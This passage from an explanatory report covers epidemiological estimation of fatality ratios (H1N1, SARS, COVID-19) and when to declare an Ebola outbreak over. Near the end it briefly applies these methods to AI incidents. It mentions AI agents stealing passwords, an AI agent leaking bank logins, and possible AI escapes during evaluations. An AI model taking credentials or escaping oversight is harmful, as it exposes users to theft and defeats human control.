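| June | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 / 2,000 = 5% |

An official who saw only the last column would conclude that the virus weakened in May and became 20 times deadlier in June. Even the May figure is two and a half times too high, because laboratory testing still missed 12,000 people.

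In 2009, Milwaukee tried to test everyone with influenza symptoms, and until May 20 about 3% of its confirmed cases were in hospital. The share rose to 6–8% over the following weeks. Presanis and colleagues concluded that the city had begun testing fewer mild cases, so for that part of their analysis they used only the 763 cases up to May 20, out of 3,278.

The same shift became official policy in mid-2009, when WHO advised countries to concentrate testing on severe and fatal cases, as Van Kerkhove and colleagues recount. The advice made sense because some laboratories had used up their supplies on routine samples and could no longer test the very ill. But it meant that confirmed cases from July could not be compared with those from May.

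### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

By July 10, 2009, countries had reported nearly 100,000 cases and 429 deaths, a ratio of about 0.4%. Four days later, Garske, Legrand and colleagues (2009) explained in *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic* that this ratio could be too high because mild cases were missed, or too low because some patients already counted as cases might still die. They thought Mexico's high ratio more likely reflected a focus on severe cases than a deadlier strain, and they suspected that the American figures were starting to show the same bias.

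To deal with the missing cases, they proposed splitting the ratio into two parts that are easier to measure:

case fatality ratio = (share of cases admitted to hospital) × (share of hospital patients who die)

The first share comes from the start of the outbreak, when health workers can still find and follow nearly every case. The second comes from hospital patients later on. In the imaginary city, multiplying the two shares (2% × 5%) would give the correct answer of 0.1%. The second share stays at 5% in all three months because the laboratory never stops testing hospital patients. The first share, however, has to come from a group in which somebody looked for the mild cases. If the official used the tests from May, the first share would be 5% instead of 2%, and the final answer would be 0.25% again.

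The method also needs far fewer people. Suppose the true ratio is 0.5%, 5% of cases go to hospital, and officials want an estimate within about half of the true value. Following cases and counting deaths would take 3,200 cases, which produce about 16 deaths, and chance can move a count of 16 by about half (1.96/√16 ≈ 0.49). Garske and colleagues calculated that the two-part method needs 1,100 early cases once 200 people have entered hospital, or 425 once 500 have. One hospital patient in ten dies in this scenario, so 200 patients provide about 20 deaths.

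Milder diseases take longer to identify as mild. For a milder virus that kills 0.2% of cases, the simple approach needs 8,000 cases, while the two-part method needs 1,300 cases and 500 hospital patients. With only 200 hospital patients there would be about 8 deaths, and no number of early cases could make up for having so few.

The two-part method fails if hospitals change whom they admit. Early in the pandemic, Mexico and some other countries admitted every case to slow the spread, and some countries admitted all pregnant women, according to the review for WHO. Admission in those places was weak evidence of how ill a patient was. Garske and colleagues suggested counting intensive care admissions instead, because the rules for those probably change less, provided that the units are not full.

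They tested the other error, caused by the delay before deaths, on a simulated pandemic of the kind Britain might expect. For much of the epidemic, dividing deaths by cases gave a ratio that was far too low, with a narrow confidence interval that made it look precise. Dividing deaths by settled cases gave a closer ratio, but it was still too low because people with mild influenza recover in four to seven days, while those who died in the 1918 pandemic took nine days on average. A third method, which corrects for the delay (the next section explains how), was more reliable throughout.

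None of the three methods was precise in the first weeks of the simulation, when there were few cases, and Garske and colleagues thought officials might do better to report upper and lower bounds. Correcting for delay also does not account for mild cases that nobody has found, so the simulation does not show that this correction is enough in a real outbreak.

### How far apart the published estimates were

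Researchers eventually published at least 77 estimates of the ratio for whole populations, in 50 studies. The estimates ranged from less than 1 death per 100,000 people to more than 10,000. Much of this spread came from the choice of denominator. Estimates based on laboratory-confirmed cases went up to 13,500 per 100,000, while those based on people with symptoms went up to 1,200 and those based on all infections were between 1 and 10.

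Differences in age and in the numerator also affected the ratios. Among people with symptoms, the risk of death rose substantially with age, so a city with many old people would have a higher ratio than a younger one even if both counted perfectly. The figure of 0.02% from the blood surveys is 20 per 100,000, twice the top of the range for infections, probably because Van Kerkhove and colleagues used modelled deaths, which are much more numerous than confirmed ones.

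Anyone comparing two countries' ratios in 2009 therefore had to check what each country had counted before drawing a conclusion about the virus, but the ratios usually circulated without that information.

### Ways to fix the denominator

One remedy is to choose a group of people early and find out what happens to all of them. Britain and several other countries followed their first few hundred confirmed cases closely. Health workers who also trace and test the contacts of those cases will find people too mildly ill to have seen a doctor.

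Investigators in Mexico did something similar in La Gloria, a village of 1,575 people where 616 fell ill between February and April. They attributed no deaths to the outbreak. With that many cases, the ratio could still have been as high as 0.6%, but the result was good evidence against 3.5%. The large caveat is that a laboratory had confirmed the new virus in only one villager.

When no single place has counted everybody, researchers can sometimes combine data from places that counted different things. Presanis and colleagues had good data on mild cases from Milwaukee and on severe ones from New York. They multiplied the share of people with symptoms who saw a doctor (about half, according to surveys), the share of those patients who went to hospital, and the share of hospital patients who died, with an allowance for deaths outside hospital. They estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms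 died. They also made an estimate using a telephone survey that asked New Yorkers whether they had recently had an influenza-like illness. So many said yes that the estimated share who died was seven to nine times lower. Some of those people may have had a different infection, which the researchers couldn't check by telephone.

A blood survey can settle part of that question, because most people who catch a virus develop antibodies whether or not they felt ill. But some people had antibodies that reacted to the 2009 virus before it appeared, so researchers need samples from before and after the outbreak. Van Kerkhove and colleagues collected results from 19 countries, based on about 90,000 samples, and found that about 5% of people had such antibodies beforehand. Using the studies that sampled both periods, they estimated that 24% of people caught the virus in its first year, including nearly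 half of those aged 5 to 19 and 11% of those over 64.

New Zealand is an example of how much the death rate depends on who gets counted. *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population* used a national blood survey to estimate that 18.3% of New Zealanders, or about 782,000 people, had caught the virus. About 45% of the people with antibodies remembered no symptoms, and testing at clinics would not have found people who never felt ill. Based on 35 known deaths, the virus killed about 0.008% of people with symptoms and 0.004% of everyone infected.

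Blood surveys also have weaknesses. Antibodies fade, some infected people never develop them, vaccination can produce them too, and laboratories measure them differently. Van Kerkhove and colleagues had no data from mainland Africa or Latin America, so they had to assume that infection rates there were similar to those elsewhere. For responders, the greatest drawback is the delay, because a survey can only count infections that have already happened, and no validated blood test was widely available in the summer of 2009. Following a defined group of people gives a less complete count, but it can start with the first case.

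### Did WHO overreact?

WHO raised its pandemic alert to Phase 6, the highest level, on June 11, 2009. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how much harm it did. Phase 5, declared on April 29, meant sustained spread between people in one of WHO's regions, and Phase 6 meant sustained spread in more than one. Also on June 11, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic's severity as "moderate". People therefore heard that the alert was at its highest level for a disease from which most patients recovered without treatment.

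A year later, the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe released critical reports on the same day, as WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 21* (2010) records. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Spins New Defence Of Its Swine Flu Response* (2010), the critics charged that WHO had overstated the threat to the benefit of drug companies and had quietly changed its definition of a pandemic. They had some grounds for suspicion, because certain governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at Phase 6 and WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010.

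Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, called this degree of anonymity "unprecedented". Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reports that she conceded her editorial had cited some overestimates of the manufacturers' vaccine income.

WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal definition. A 2003 document did describe pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* reports that WHO explained this as a likely scenario if H5N1 bird flu, a much deadlier virus, began to spread easily between people. In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ*, Chan denied that WHO had provoked unjustified fear and pointed to her statement of June 11.

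The review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. Chan had proposed the review herself, which might be a reason for caution, but the members came from outside WHO's staff, had full access to its internal documents, and criticised it freely. They noted that WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to trigger vaccine contracts. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, summarised the committee as concluding that WHO did not exaggerate the severity. The committee itself argued more narrowly that critics could reasonably judge WHO only by what people knew at the time, and that the early evidence had led many experts to expect a worse pandemic.

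The committee was probably right on that point, as Wilson and Baker's estimates illustrate. If a fifth of Americans had fallen ill, the bottom of their range would have meant about 250 deaths in the United States and the top about 37,000. The range, published in July 2009, was already far below Mexico's figures, so a critic could say that WHO should have relaxed then, but governments had to order vaccine before anyone could narrow the range. In August a panel advising the US president set out a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, the midpoint of which turned out to be about five times too high.

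WHO's critics had a better case on the definition. The committee found that WHO had invited suspicion by changing some of its web pages without notice to remove the conflict with its formal definition. It also faulted WHO for using "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for one patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic. In 2008 WHO had considered and rejected a numerical severity index because conditions differed too much between countries, so it had a precise scale for the spread of a pandemic but none for its severity.

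The confusion led some countries to take emergency measures when WHO changed the phase, before they had a single case. It also outlasted the emergency. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Declares Flu Pandemic Over; Experts Behind Response To Be Revealed* (2010) still described the phases as measuring an increasing threat level when it reported the end of the pandemic. Chan acknowledged then that experts widely agreed the phases needed review, particularly over severity.

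The committee proposed leaving severity out of the definition of a pandemic and rating it separately, as US officials later did when they scored the 2009 pandemic on a two-part scale. It wanted WHO to define its terms in numbers, use several indicators such as hospital admissions and deaths, and state how uncertain each estimate was. It also wanted WHO to rate every influenza epidemic this way, so that staff would have practice before the next pandemic.

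## COVID-19 in early 2020 and the correction for outcomes still to come

Early figures for COVID-19 contained two errors that had also occurred in previous outbreaks. In 2009, health services missed most of the people infected with the new influenza virus, so it looked deadlier than it was. In 2003, many SARS patients were still ill when officials counted the deaths, which made the disease look too mild. Statisticians learned to correct for outcomes that have not happened yet, and several teams applied this correction to COVID-19 in early 2020.

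### SARS in 2003: a ratio that kept rising

Early in the SARS outbreak, CDC, the US public health agency, put the case fatality ratio at about 3%. Officials later quoted 6 to 7%, according to CIDRAP's *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (2003). On May 7 the worldwide count was 6,903 cases and 495 deaths, a ratio of 7.2%, but WHO announced that the real ratio was more like 14 to 15%.

During the 2003 SARS epidemic, the apparent fatality rate rose because people divided deaths by cases too early. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005), in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio*, recall that some people concluded the virus was evolving to become more lethal, which added to the public alarm. In the first week of April, 86% of the Hong Kong patients in the study had no known outcome, even though new cases were already falling. Patients who died had spent 23 days in hospital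 on average, so deaths trailed cases by about three weeks.

WHO could have raised its estimate sooner. Michael Ryan, a medical officer there, told reporters that the necessary data had arrived only in the previous few days, but also that WHO had not wanted to "panic the world" with a figure that might prove too high (Taipei Times, 2003). The second reason is weak because the crude ratio stayed in circulation in the meantime, and WHO knew it was too low.

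Ryan's worry had some basis, though. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) lists 774 deaths among 8,096 cases, a final ratio of 9.6%, which is closer to the crude 7.2% than to the corrected 14 to 15%. WHO had based its best estimates on detailed patient records from Singapore and Hong Kong, where the final ratios were 14% and 17%, so the correction worked well for those two places. But two-thirds of all cases were in mainland China, where the final ratio was 7%. Ghani and colleagues attribute much of the variation between countries to differences in how doctors defined a SARS case and assigned causes of death.

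Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by dividing deaths by the number of cases that had ended in either death or recovery. WHO thought this would give too high a figure because patients died sooner than they recovered. Galvani, Lei and Jewell (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, pointed to Hong Kong data that suggested the opposite. In the complete Hong Kong records, the time to death and the time to recovery both averaged 23 days, so the method gave reasonable answers through most of the epidemic. Nobody could have relied on the two being equal in April. The time to recovery depended partly on hospital policy, since guidelines set how long patients had to stay.

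### Correcting for deaths that have not happened yet

The standard correction estimates what share of the eventual deaths should have occurred by now. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) gives a version that needs only a count of deaths, the dates on which patients fell ill, and the usual delay between falling ill and dying.

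Let C be the number of cases so far and D the number of deaths so far. The crude ratio is b = D / C. Let π be the true ratio, meaning the share of these C people who will eventually die, and let u be the share of those eventual deaths that should already have happened. We then expect D to be about π × u × C. Dividing by C gives b = π × u, and therefore

π = b / u

To calculate u, let c(i) be the number of people who fell ill on day i and t be today's date. Let F(s) be the share of fatal cases in which the patient dies within s days of the first symptoms. Then

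u = [sum over all days i of c(i) × F(t − i)] / C

Suppose a disease kills 10% of cases and cases double every week. Suppose also that 5% of the deaths come within one week of the first symptoms, 35% within two, 70% within three and 90% within four.

| Fell ill | Cases | Share of eventual deaths that have happened | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week ago | 800 | 5% | 4 |
| 2 weeks ago | 400 | 35% | 14 |
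| 3 weeks ago | 200 | 70% | 14 |
| 4 weeks ago | 100 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 1,500 | 27% | 41 |

The crude ratio is 41 / 1,500, or 2.7%. An official can work out that u is 27% without knowing the true ratio, because u depends only on the case dates and the delays. Dividing 2.7% by 27% gives the correct 10%.

### How the error depends on growth

If cases have been growing at a steady rate r per day for some time, u no longer depends on the date. The number of people who fell ill s days ago is e^(−rs) times the number who fell ill today, and u is the average of e^(−rs) over all the delays s between first symptoms and death.

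For COVID-19, researchers often described these delays with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow deaths. One early estimate put the mean, m, at 17.8 days and the coefficient of variation, v, at 0.45. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a typical patient's delay differed from the mean by about eight days. For a gamma distribution the average works out as

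u = (1 + r × m × v²)^(−1/v²)

When cases double every 5 days, r is ln 2 / 5, or 0.139. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.139 × 17.8 × 0.2025 = 1.50, and u is 1.50^(−4.94), or about 13.5%. A disease that kills 2% of cases would appear to kill 0.27%. If every death took exactly 17.8 days, u would be only 8.5%, because there would be no quicker deaths to raise it.

| Cases double every | Share of eventual deaths that have happened | A true 2% appears as |
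|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 13.5% | 0.27% |
| 10 days | 33% | 0.66% |
| 20 days | 56% | 1.1% |

When an epidemic slows, the error shrinks because a larger share of the cases is old enough to have an outcome. This effect also explains the false alarm over SARS. If health authorities slow an epidemic from doubling every 5 days to doubling every 20, the crude ratio will eventually quadruple even though the disease hasn't changed, so the disease will seem to be getting deadlier just as the control measures start to work.

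Nishiura and colleagues tested a simpler version of the formula on the SARS records from Hong Kong. Using only the cases and deaths known by March 27, 2003, they estimated that 18.1% of patients would die, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5 to 28.1%. The final figure was 17.2%.

The match was that close partly by luck. They assumed an average of 35.9 days from first symptoms to death. Ghani and colleagues found an average of 23 days from admission to death, and adding the usual three to five days before admission gives about 27. With a mean of 27 days, the same formula would have lowered the estimate by up to a quarter, to as little as 13.6%. That would still have been much better than the roughly 3% that officials were quoting at the time.

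### From 2.3% to 0.66% in four steps

By February 11, 2020, China had reported 1,023 deaths among 44,672 laboratory-confirmed cases of COVID-19, a crude ratio of 2.3%. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London corrected this ratio in stages and published the result of each stage, so we can see how much each correction changed it.

They first estimated how long patients took to die or leave hospital after their first symptoms. Of 48 deaths in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, 24 had dates they could use. They also had data on 165 patients outside mainland China who had recovered. In a growing epidemic most patients fell ill recently, so the deaths seen so far are disproportionately the quick ones, and the team had to correct the delays for this. They estimated 17.8 days from first symptoms to death and 24.7 days to leaving hospital. They also estimated that early cases had grown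 at a rate of 0.14 per day, doubling about every five days, as in the first row of the table above.

The team then corrected the ratio for deaths still to come, which raised it by about 60%, to 3.67%. The correction would have been sevenfold if cases had been doubling every five days, but new cases in China had peaked in late January. By March 3, dividing total deaths by total cases also gave 3.67%. This match does not independently confirm the estimate, because the team had used the March totals to make it.

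The third step corrected for missed cases. Older people made up a much larger share of the reported patients in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, than in the rest of China. The team assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus, so they attributed the shortage of young patients in the records to missed cases. They also assumed that doctors had found every case among people in their fifties outside Wuhan, and scaled up the other groups to match. This lowered the estimated case fatality ratio to 1.38%.

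This still left out infected people who would not have gone to a clinic. To estimate their number, the team used test results from six flights that took foreign residents home from Wuhan around the end of January. Health workers tested passengers whether or not they felt ill, and 6 of 689 had the virus. If infection was equally common in the rest of the city, there were many more infections than cases, and the infection fatality ratio was 0.66%. With only six positive tests, the uncertainty was large (0.39 to 1.33%). The ratio was about 0.15% for people under 60 and 7.8% for those aged 80 or over.

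As an estimate of the share of infected people who die, the corrected figure of 3.67% was worse than the crude 2.3%. The crude figure was about 3.5 times the team's final estimate, and the corrected figure was more than 5.5 times that estimate.

### The same data, with a different assumption

A group at the University of Bern corrected for both errors in one model. They simulated the spread of the virus through each age group and adjusted the simulation until it matched the reported numbers and ages of cases and deaths. They then used it to estimate how many infections had gone undetected and how many deaths were still to come. For Hubei, they estimated a total of 2,450 deaths among people infected by February 11, of which 979 (40%) had occurred by that date.

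| Region (2020) | Reported deaths / reported cases | Estimated infection fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei, to February 11 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Austria, to April 14 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Baden-Württemberg, to April 16 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Bavaria, to April 16 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Spain, to April 16 | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Switzerland, to April 23 | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Lombardy, to April 25 | 17.8% | 1.4% |

The crude ratios vary by a factor of seven across the six European regions, and the corrected ratios by a factor of less than three. The crude ratios also put some places in the wrong order. Switzerland's crude ratio (second column) is higher than Hubei's, but its corrected ratio (third column) is the lowest and Hubei's is the highest.

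The estimate for Hubei is more than four times the Imperial team's figure for China as a whole. Hubei's hospitals were under much greater strain than those elsewhere in China, which may account for some of the gap, but a lot of it comes from the Bern group's assumption that doctors had found every infected person aged 80 or over, since old people with the disease were usually ill enough to seek care. The Imperial team relied on the flights, which implied that doctors had missed many old people too. The Bern group objected that people who can travel may be healthier than average. They also acknowledged that their estimate would fall in proportion if doctors had missed some of the old people, though it would fall below 0.5% only if doctors had missed more than 85% of them.

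Reported cases and deaths alone cannot show how severe a disease is, because a mild disease with many missed cases and a severe one with few can produce the same counts. The Bern group could check its European results against blood surveys. In Spain, for example, the model estimated that 5.7% of people had been infected, and a national survey found 5.0%. The group cited no such survey for Hubei. When it reran the model using only the data available before new cases in Hubei peaked, the estimates were higher still.

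### The Diamond Princess

Responders needed a group of people in which no infection had gone unnoticed, and in February 2020 they found one on a cruise ship. A passenger who had left the Diamond Princess in Hong Kong tested positive on February 1. Japan quarantined the ship at Yokohama with 3,711 people on board and began testing them, oldest first. By February 20 it had found 619 infections. Of the people infected, 318 had no symptoms when they were counted, so testing only sick people would have missed about half of the infections.

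Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, applied Nishiura's correction to the ship's figures up to March 5, which included seven deaths. They estimated that 1.3% of infected people and 2.6% of those with symptoms would die. Because there were so few deaths, the interval for the 1.3% estimate was wide, from 0.38% to 3.6%.

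The passengers were 58 years old on average, so these figures do not apply directly to a country. To adjust for age, the researchers calculated that the ship would have had about 15 deaths among the 301 people with symptoms, or 5%, if patients had died at the crude rate reported in China for their age group. Their own estimate of 2.6% was about half that, so they halved China's crude ratio of 2.3% to get 1.2%. Halving it again to include people without symptoms gave 0.6% for all infections. Both results are close to the Imperial team's.

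By March 25, 10 of the 712 people eventually found to be infected had died, or 1.4%, close to the estimate of 1.3%. The estimate for people over 70 was less accurate. Russell and colleagues had put it at 6.4%, but *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 11 deaths among 330 infected passengers of that age, or 3.3%. The Imperial team's age-specific ratios also implied about twice as many deaths among those on board as had occurred by late March. People who go on long cruises may be healthier than others their age, or the passengers may have received better care.

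The figure of 2.6% for people with symptoms was also affected by censoring, because Russell and colleagues had allowed for deaths still to come but not for symptoms that had yet to appear. Some passengers tested positive before they felt ill, and a later analysis concluded that about 82% of those infected had symptoms at some point. Dividing 1.3% by 0.82 gives about 1.6%.

### How the early estimates held up

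*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combines more than 2,000 blood surveys with estimates of total deaths. The median ratio across countries fell from 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% by January 2021, possibly because treatment improved. Thomas and Marks (2021), in *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, found ratios mostly between 0.5% and 0.8%. The Imperial team's estimate of 0.66% and the ship-based estimate of 0.6%, both available by the end of March 2020, were therefore about right.

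The ratio differed more than thirtyfold between countries, largely because of age, so no single number could fit all of them. The later analysis puts the risk at about 1.0% for a 60-year-old, which is between the Imperial team's 0.6% for people in their fifties and 1.9% for those in their sixties. It therefore also supports the team's age pattern.

Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Bias from Time- and Severity- Dependent Reporting Rates*, note that a WHO fatality rate of 3.4% was widely circulated in early March. It matched deaths divided by confirmed cases. By March 23 the same calculation gave 4.4%, and dividing deaths by only the cases that had ended in death or recovery gave 13.0%. Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020), in *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, gave a range that was more useful to planners.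 Using data up to March 5, they advised considering 0.25 to 3.0% and thought the true value was probably towards the lower end.

### Why one correction can be worse than none

Right-censoring lowers the crude ratio and ascertainment bias raises it. If health workers find a share q of all infections and know of every death so far, the two errors combine as

crude ratio = infection fatality ratio × u / q

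When u and q are about equal, the two errors roughly cancel and the crude ratio is nearly right by accident. Correcting only one of them then makes the estimate worse. Suppose the true infection fatality ratio is 1%, u is 13.5% (as when cases double every five days), and q is 9.2% (an estimate for Wuhan from early 2020). The crude ratio is then 1.5%, which is fairly close. Correcting only for the delay gives 10.9%, and correcting only for missed cases gives 0.14%.

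*Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues, 2020) gives a crude ratio of deaths to confirmed cases of 2.5% for Hubei, and 18% (interval 11 to 81%) after correction for deaths still to come. The 18% figure was defensible at the time as an estimate of how many confirmed patients would die, but it was more than ten times too high as an estimate of the risk to anyone who caught the virus. Another team applied the same kind of correction to figures up to February 11 and got 12.2% for Wuhan and 0.9% for China outside Hubei. The team attributed the high figure in Wuhan largely to overwhelmed hospitals and warned that missed cases could also be inflating its estimates.

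On May 1, 2009, early in the influenza pandemic, the United States had 399 confirmed cases and 2 deaths, a crude fatality rate of 0.5%. Nishiura and colleagues corrected for the delay between illness and death and got 1.2%, but warned that they had not corrected for undiagnosed cases. Later work put the risk of death for Americans with symptoms at about 0.05%, so the crude figure was ten times too high and the corrected figure was about 25 times too high.

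For SARS, correcting for the delay was enough. Blood tests on patients' contacts and in the wider community found very few infections that doctors had missed, so q was close to 1. But in April 2003, before those results were available, an official had no firm grounds for ruling out a disease like the 2009 influenza, for which the same correction would have been badly wrong.

Correcting for both errors helps only if the estimate of q is reasonably good. The 9.2% came from 8 infections among 565 Japanese residents flown home from Wuhan. Five more of them tested positive during quarantine. Kobayashi and colleagues then varied two unknowns, how long the virus remains detectable and how often the test misses it, and got values of q from 0.2 to 3.1%. This lowered the estimated infection fatality ratio to between 0.02 and 0.27%, well below what later surveys found.

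### When nobody knows the delay

The correction also needs F, the distribution of delays, and early in an outbreak there may be too few deaths to estimate it. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* gives two sources for F, past outbreaks and the first hospital patients. For influenza in 2009, Nishiura and colleagues took the delays from historical records of H1N1. When they varied these delays within plausible limits, their estimate for the United States ranged from 0.8% to 4.5%.

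Data from the first patients also leave the delay to death uncertain. Using only its 24 deaths, the Imperial team estimated that the mean delay was probably between 15.7 and 49.7 days. With cases doubling every five days and the same relative spread of delays, a crude fatality ratio of 0.27% would mean a true ratio of 1.6% at the low end of that range and 20% at the high end. After the epidemic in China had declined, the team added national totals and narrowed the range to between 16.9 and 19.2 days. Thomas and Marks likewise found that estimates of the delay stabilize only once exponential growth has ended, which is too late for the most urgent decisions.

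Responders to a new kind of AI incident may have no past incident from which to estimate the delay between a case and its outcome. They may have better case dates than a health ministry does, because computer systems keep logs. Hugging Face, for example, could date thousands of the agents' actions. But no one has published a distribution of the time between an AI agent's theft of a password and a criminal's use of it. That delay might also be less stable than the time a virus takes to kill, which is roughly the same from one city to the next, because a thief can decide to wait.

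What responders can do is try several delays and report the range of results. Ghani and colleagues recommend a range over a single figure whenever more than 60% of outcomes are unknown. This works even before anyone has come to harm. With C cases, no deaths so far and a share u of the eventual deaths due by now, the highest true ratio still compatible with the data at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/(u × C))

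On April 21, 2009, the United States had 42 influenza cases and no deaths. Nishiura and colleagues calculated that the case fatality ratio could still be as high as 21%, because the 42 cases provided only as much information as about 13 cases with known outcomes.

Suppose that an AI agent has leaked 200 bank logins and that a week later nobody has lost any money. If half of such thefts usually happen within a week, the 200 accounts count as 100 settled cases, and the bank can rule out losses for more than about 3% of the customers. If only a tenth happen that soon, the accounts count as 20 settled cases, and losses for as many as 14% of the customers remain possible. Even the higher figure assumes that each account is a separate risk, as each patient roughly is, but a single thief with the whole list could empty all 200 accounts in one night.

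## Ebola in Congo, 2018 to 2020, and deciding that an outbreak is over

Health authorities also have to judge when an outbreak has ended, usually from an absence of new cases. If they declare it over too early, they send home the people who would have detected the next case, but waiting too long ties up staff and money needed for other diseases. For Ebola, which has killed 25% to 90% of known patients in past outbreaks, WHO has a fixed rule for making this decision. In April 2020, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was within days of meeting it when a man in the eastern city of Beni died of the disease.

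### The 42-day rule

A country can declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. The count starts when the last patient tests negative for the second time or, if the patient died, at the safe burial. When WHO (2014) declared the end of an outbreak in Nigeria, it explained that 42 days is twice the longest incubation period (the time between catching the virus and falling ill), which WHO puts at 21 days.

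Anyone the last patient infected should fall ill within the first 21 days. The second 21 days can be read as an allowance for an unnoticed patient who infected someone else. But Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto (2016), in *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015*, object that no theory justifies using the incubation period or doubling it.

The 42 days count only if the country is looking for cases, since a country that tested no one could also reach day 42 without reporting any. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) requires active surveillance to be "demonstrably in place" throughout, along with good diagnostic capacity.

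### Day 40

Congo's health ministry declared the outbreak on August 1, 2018, in North Kivu, a province with long-running armed conflict. By early 2020 the outbreak seemed to be ending. According to WHO's *Ebola virus disease* (2020), the last known patient left a treatment centre on March 3 after two negative tests, so the ministry could expect to declare it over in mid-April.

On April 10, a laboratory in Beni confirmed a new case after the country had gone 52 days without one. *Investigation of and Strategies to Control the Final Cluster*, by Keita, Polonsky and colleagues, counts that date as day 40 of the 42-day countdown to declaring the outbreak over. An international committee was meeting the same day to consider whether the outbreak was still a global emergency.

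The patient, a taxi driver, had died on April 9, but his symptoms had begun on March 25. So for 16 days someone in Beni had Ebola while the official count of new cases stood at zero. He had spent a night at a health centre, which discharged him while he was still ill, and five other people probably caught the virus there. One of them died on March 29. Her test was so weakly positive that officials recorded her as not having Ebola, and they didn't correct the record until July.

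Responders followed 971 of the cluster's 1,028 contacts, vaccinated 781, and housed the 31 at highest risk in supervised facilities. The cluster ended with eight cases, five of them fatal. The ministry started a new 42-day count in mid-May and declared the outbreak over on June 25, 2020. WHO's total that day was 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths, later revised to 3,481 and 2,299. This was then the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, though *Notes from the Field* reports that another outbreak in Congo overtook it in 2026.

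One confirmed patient was unaccounted for in the second countdown. This person had run away from a treatment centre in April, and WHO still listed them as missing in a notice covering the week to May 19. Under the rule, the countdown starts from the last patient's recovery or burial, but nobody knew whether this patient had recovered or died. By late June more than two months had passed since the escape, so the remaining danger was probably small.

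### How much a quiet period proves

Silence is evidence of containment only in proportion to the chance that responders would have seen new cases. Suppose officials think an outbreak is equally likely to be over or still running. Let d be the probability that, if it is still running, they would have found a new case by now. If they have found none, the probability that it is still running is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

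If d is 90%, the silence lowers that probability from 50% to 9%. If d is 20%, it falls only to 44%. If nobody is looking, the probability stays at 50% no matter how long the silence lasts.

In Congo, d was much higher in June than in April. From April 13 to 19, just after the new case, laboratories tested 1,030 samples for Ebola. WHO called the rate of alerts (reports of possible cases) "suboptimal" because COVID-19 and other emergencies had drawn staff away. From June 15 to 21, laboratories tested 3,219 samples. By then, responders were receiving about 2,790 alerts a day and investigating more than 99% of them within 24 hours. A week without cases in June was therefore much better evidence that the outbreak was over than a week without cases in early April.

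Searching this hard means investigating many false alarms. Keita, Polonsky and colleagues evaluated Beni's alert system and counted 194,768 alerts and 801 confirmed cases over the outbreak, or about 243 alerts for each case.

The same test applies to OpenAI's restart of its evaluations on July 7, 2026, because a lack of escapes was reassuring only if someone would have noticed an escape.

### Why some chains end by themselves

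A missed case does not always start a new outbreak, because the patient may happen to infect nobody. Let R be the reproduction number and q the probability that a chain of infections starting from one case eventually dies out. If the first patient infects n people, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability q^n. Suppose that all patients are equally infectious, so that the number each one infects varies only by chance and follows a Poisson distribution. Averaging q^n over that distribution gives

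q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.5, the probability q that the chain from one missed case dies out is about 0.42. With five missed cases in separate places, the probability that all five chains die out is 0.42^5, or about 0.013.

If R is below 1, every chain of transmission eventually ends. The first case leads to R further cases on average, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the average chain has 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) cases. That is 2.5 cases when R is 0.6 and 20 when R is 0.95, so an official who knows only that R is below 1 could still face a long wait.

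Ebola patients are far from equally infectious. Most infect nobody and a few infect many. Statisticians describe this with a second number, k, which is smaller when spread is more uneven, and the equation becomes

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

*Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) uses k = 0.18 for Ebola. Both columns use R = 1.5, but their results are very different.

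| Event | Even spread | Uneven spread (k = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| A patient infects nobody | 22% | 67% |
| One chain dies out | 42% | 89% |
| Five separate chains all die out | 1.3% | 55% |

Uneven spread makes it more likely that the chain of infection from a missed case dies out, but the chains that survive tend to grow in sudden jumps. When R is below 1, the average chain still has 1 / (1 − R) cases in total, but many chains are single cases and a few are large clusters.

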